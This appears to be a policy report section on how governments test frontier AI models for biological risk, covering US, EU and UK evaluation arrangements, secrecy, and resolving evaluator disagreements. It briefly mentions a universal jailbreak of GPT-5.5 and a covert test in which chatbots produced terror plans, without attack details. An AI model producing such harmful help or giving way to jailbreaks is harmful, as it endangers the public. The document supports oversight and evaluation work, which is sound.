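SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that improvising as the US government did in June would be much more dangerous in biology, where experts agree less about which abilities count as dangerous. SecureBio evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in governments paying for more evaluation. Its argument fits the timetable all the same, since most of what evaluators could do in the first few days depends on earlier work:

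- **Stored baselines.** An agency should run its private tests on each important model at release and keep every answer, along with the scores of experts and novices on the same questions. It should also keep copies of the leading open-weight models so that it can put new requests to them.
- **Cleared experts.** Specialists need security clearance, contracts and practice in grading before anyone asks them to read hazardous answers overnight. There should be enough of them to test a model during an outbreak.
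- **Access to models.** SecureBio wants independent evaluators to have meaningful access to frontier models before release, and would offer developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit to tests and act on the findings. A team that already has an account, and a version of the model without safeguards, can begin within the hour.
- **A severity scale for biology.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the shared work on severity beyond hacking. A biological version would need worked examples that experts have scored in advance, because nobody can settle a disagreement by running the attack.
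- **A secure way to report findings.** A researcher who discovers a biological jailbreak on a Sunday should know whom to tell, and somebody should be there to answer.
- **A study on standby.** Ethics approval, harmless tasks, marking schemes and a pool of volunteers could all be in place, leaving only the model to be chosen.
- **Regular laboratory trials.** A trial that started every six months would still lag behind the newest model, but by less than the 2025 trial does now, and after several rounds researchers could begin to see whether rising test scores go with rising success in the laboratory.

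## Who runs the test, and who is believed

Stored baselines and practised graders are of little use if evaluators cannot get access to the model, or if nobody believes their report. To test a model for biological risk, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards, staff with clearance for sensitive biology, secret test questions and the freedom to publish. With clearance, staff can read hazardous answers, and intelligence agencies can tell them what real attackers are trying to do.

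An evaluator that needs staff with security clearance, secret questions and a developer's cooperation will find it hard to be both open and independent. People with clearance usually need official permission to publish what they learn. If the questions are secret, readers can't judge whether the test was any good. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to the model without its safeguards also has a reason to write a lenient report. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so access is easy, but the other difficulties remain.

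### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including users' account records | Weakest, because a bad result can cost it sales | Knows the model best, but knows less than governments about attackers | Can start at once |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Can refuse fees that depend on the result, but needs to be invited back | Often strong in biology | SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings in four days |
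| CAISI | Voluntary agreements, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Separate from developers, but exposed to political pressure | Can call on specialists across government | Tested Fable 5's revised safeguards within 18 days |
| UK AISI | Voluntary, and since September 2026 sometimes only after US testing | Separate from developers and from the US government | More than 100 technical staff | Found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours |
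| Defence and intelligence bodies | Voluntary under the US order of June 2026 | Separate from developers, but outsiders can rarely check their work | Best informed about attackers | Cleared staff are at hand, but sharing results can be slow |

The speeds come from different tasks, so they don't show which tester is fastest.

A developer's report that its own model is dangerous is easier to believe than a report that it is safe, because reporting danger normally costs the company money. This is only a rough guide, since an alarming report can also advertise the model's power or help the company argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

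Outside evaluators can limit the influence of money. SecureBio does some assessments unpaid and asks companies to cover the cost of others. It discloses which arrangement it used and never accepts funding that depends on the result. If it thinks its access was too limited, it says so in its public report. Evaluators still depend on developers to invite them back, however. A government could reduce that dependence by paying evaluators itself and making access a condition of its contracts with developers.

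CAISI has agreements with the main US developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Testing after release matters most in a crisis, because the alarm may be about a model that people already use.

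But CAISI's position is insecure. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

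The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, so any agency that hires them will face suspicions about their loyalty. People also move from government to industry. Matt Clifford, who used to advise Britain's prime minister on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. An agency can ask staff to sell their shares and keep staff away from tests of a former employer's models. If it excludes everyone with industry experience, it may not be able to test the models well.

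The dispute also affects how outsiders would interpret a test result. If a US agency reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, some people would suspect retaliation, and if Anthropic denied it, others would suspect self-interest. A second tester with no stake in the dispute would be useful, which is one of the best arguments for continuing to give UK AISI models to test.

Some tests need no cooperation from the developer. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a covert test of commercial chatbots that it had run without telling any of their developers beforehand. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes the test, which was not about biology. A covert tester sees the product as customers do, and the developer cannot prepare for the test. But the tester cannot switch off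 the safeguards or see the account records, and the developer may suspend the account halfway through.

### What the American order covers

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the government forced Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed the order that now governs early access to models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft a few hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

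The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up three steps:

- Agencies build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
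- The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to partners, which can be well before its public release. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, likewise describes the finished framework as a test of hacking. So for biological risk, the United States seems to depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements, with no fixed period for testing and no published rule about what happens if a developer refuses.

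The framework may also leave out open-weight models, for which a test before release matters most. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the framework applies to certain models whose developers don't release their code.

Even with these gaps, an agency with access to a model before release could record a baseline for a later emergency. To do so, it would have to ask the model about biology, which the order does not require.

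### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

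Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents in August and sued for them on 1 September. Two weeks later it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out except the names of two officials who took part in the discussion.

The parties then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused that as well. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of what it held back:

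| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

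The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also said the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

Other federal steps in the autumn also left the framework closed. In late September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The refusal to Protect Democracy came after both steps. An auditor might check whether a developer follows its own testing rules, but neither step gives an evaluator a legal right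 of access to a model.

The US government has shown that it can publish guidance on AI incidents. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists severity scores, drills and independent external auditors among the recommended preparations. The practices concern agents that act without instruction, so they don't fill the gap in guidance on biological misuse.

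### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for some secrecy. It helps stop developers from training models on the questions. Attackers could also learn from a published test which abilities the government does and doesn't watch for. In biology, the questions may contain hazardous information. Developers may also be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if they trust the agency to keep the results confidential.

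The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on digital rights, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The reasons for hiding test questions don't apply very well to a legal interpretation, because an attacker gains nothing from learning which statute lets an agency ask for a model.

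In Protect Democracy's objection, Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them first, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The objection has some force even though the framework is voluntary and the order forbids compulsory approval, because a company that has watched the government suspend a rival's model within a day may not feel free to refuse.

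In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the order giving the NSA's director authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, because no outside expert can then catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as a third party. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and Liu chose the named centres for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so assessing biological risk would require other centres with pathogen specialists.

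An agency could keep most of its secrets and still answer these critics. This division is a suggestion, not any government's policy:

| Part of the evaluation | Publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hazardous answers | No | Leaks would spoil the test and might help attackers |
| Pass mark | To allies and cleared legislators | A developer could tune a model to land just below it |
| Type of attacker assumed | In general terms | Readers need it to interpret the result, and a broad description reveals little |
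| Who decides, how fast, and under what law | Yes | The public cannot hold anyone responsible without it |
| That a test took place, and its conclusion | Yes, after any urgent fix | Otherwise a rumour is all that people have |

The unpublished framework may contain a pass mark or other details that deserve protection, but it is unlikely that all seven pages do.

### Europe's legal power

The European Union relies less on goodwill, because its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the law, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. If it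 finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power solves the problem officials faced in RAND Europe's exercises, where they had to accept whatever the developer chose to tell them. It may not do so quickly, because the Commission has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and a developer can contest its demands. The power also applies only to models on the European market, so it does not help with a model that a developer offers only to selected American organisations.

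To use a legal right of access, the Commission would also need skilled biologists and a good set of secret test questions. It could hire the biologists and borrow the questions from an evaluator such as SecureBio, but it would have to arrange both before an emergency. In the meantime, the power is most useful as a threat, because a developer that knows the Commission can demand access has more reason to agree terms early.

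### Britain's money and its missing models

UK AISI, by contrast, has plenty of expertise but no power to demand a model. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, and that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

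Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the aim was to secure American systems first.

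That reason makes sense for hacking, where a few weeks' head start lets defenders repair the flaws a model finds. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can protect a population in 30 days, and the delay mainly postpones a second team's chance to notice something the first missed. If the alarm came during that period, British ministers would have to rely on an American result, possibly a classified one.

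In October the British government announced £120 million more for UK AISI, equal to almost two years of its current funding. It also committed £165 million to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million of this is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

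The laboratory's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports. It will be an independent non-profit, working with the UK Health Security Agency and the government's defence laboratory, among others. Its role is close to what people who want to look beyond the models themselves have asked for. It will not judge whether models are dangerous, which leaves the testing to UK AISI.

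OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, computing and support, along with access to their most capable relevant models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" on AI. The credits don't go to UK AISI, but they give the government something to lose if its evaluators publish a harsh report on either company. A firm contract that guarantees this support regardless of what UK AISI finds would reduce that concern.

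A more immediate risk in an outbreak is that another US order like the one in June, which barred foreign nationals, could cut British scientists off from the models they were using to design treatments. The laboratory could protect itself by keeping a capable open-weight model ready as a substitute.

### When two evaluators disagree

Suppose two governments test the same model and disagree about whether to restrict it. They may have different evidence, for example because one team tried harder to elicit the model's capabilities. They may have different threat models, with one considering novices and the other trained biologists. Or they may agree on both but set different thresholds for action. More testing can resolve a disagreement over evidence. Resolving a disagreement over threat models requires intelligence about likely attackers, and a disagreement over thresholds is political.

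NTI's working group plans to separate these causes in an exercise. Two agencies could do the same during a real dispute if each reran its own decision using one of the other agency's inputs in place of its own.

In an invented example, Agency A finds that the model solves a laboratory problem in 30% of attempts. It worries about trained biologists, who could ask five times and recognise a correct answer, which gives them an 83% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Agency A recommends a restriction because its threshold is a 50% chance of getting a correct answer. Agency B puts less effort into testing the model and measures 18%. It worries about novices, who can use only the first answer they get, and its threshold is 70%, so it recommends no restriction.

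| Change to Agency A's assessment | Chance that the attacker gets usable help | Threshold | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | Yes |
| Use B's measurement (18% per attempt) | 63% | 50% | Yes |
| Use B's attacker (a novice) | 30% | 50% | No |
| Use B's threshold | 83% | 70% | Yes |

Agency A would recommend a restriction with either agency's score, 30% or 18%, and only a different choice of attacker would change its recommendation. A newspaper would probably still report that the scores differed and quote scientists arguing about whose test was better.

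By contrast, no single change would alter Agency B's recommendation. Agency B would have to accept the attacker that Agency A assumes and either Agency A's measurement or its threshold. Both agencies should therefore discuss which attackers are realistic before they argue about scores.

An ally with clearance can investigate a difference in scores further. Each team can mark a sample of the answers the other collected, without knowing which model wrote them, to check whether they mark differently. Both teams can also run their tests on identical copies of an open-weight model. If their scores differ by the same amount as on the suspect model, their procedures are probably responsible. If their scores agree, the developer may have given them different versions of the suspect model.

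The public has much less information. If both agencies publish their scores with uncertainty ranges, the attacker they assumed and the threshold they used, an informed reader can check how each agency's conclusion changes under the other's assumptions. If they publish only their recommendations, nobody outside can tell whether the dispute is scientific or political. The public was in roughly this position in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5 and the government released no evidence.

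A government that keeps its threshold secret can prove later that it didn't change it. Before the test, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the document containing the rule. The string doesn't reveal the rule, as long as the document also includes random text to prevent guessing. After the test, the government shows the document to an ally or to a committee of cleared legislators, who calculate the string again. If anybody had changed the threshold after seeing the result, the two strings would not match. The check takes little effort, but it can't show that the threshold was sensible.
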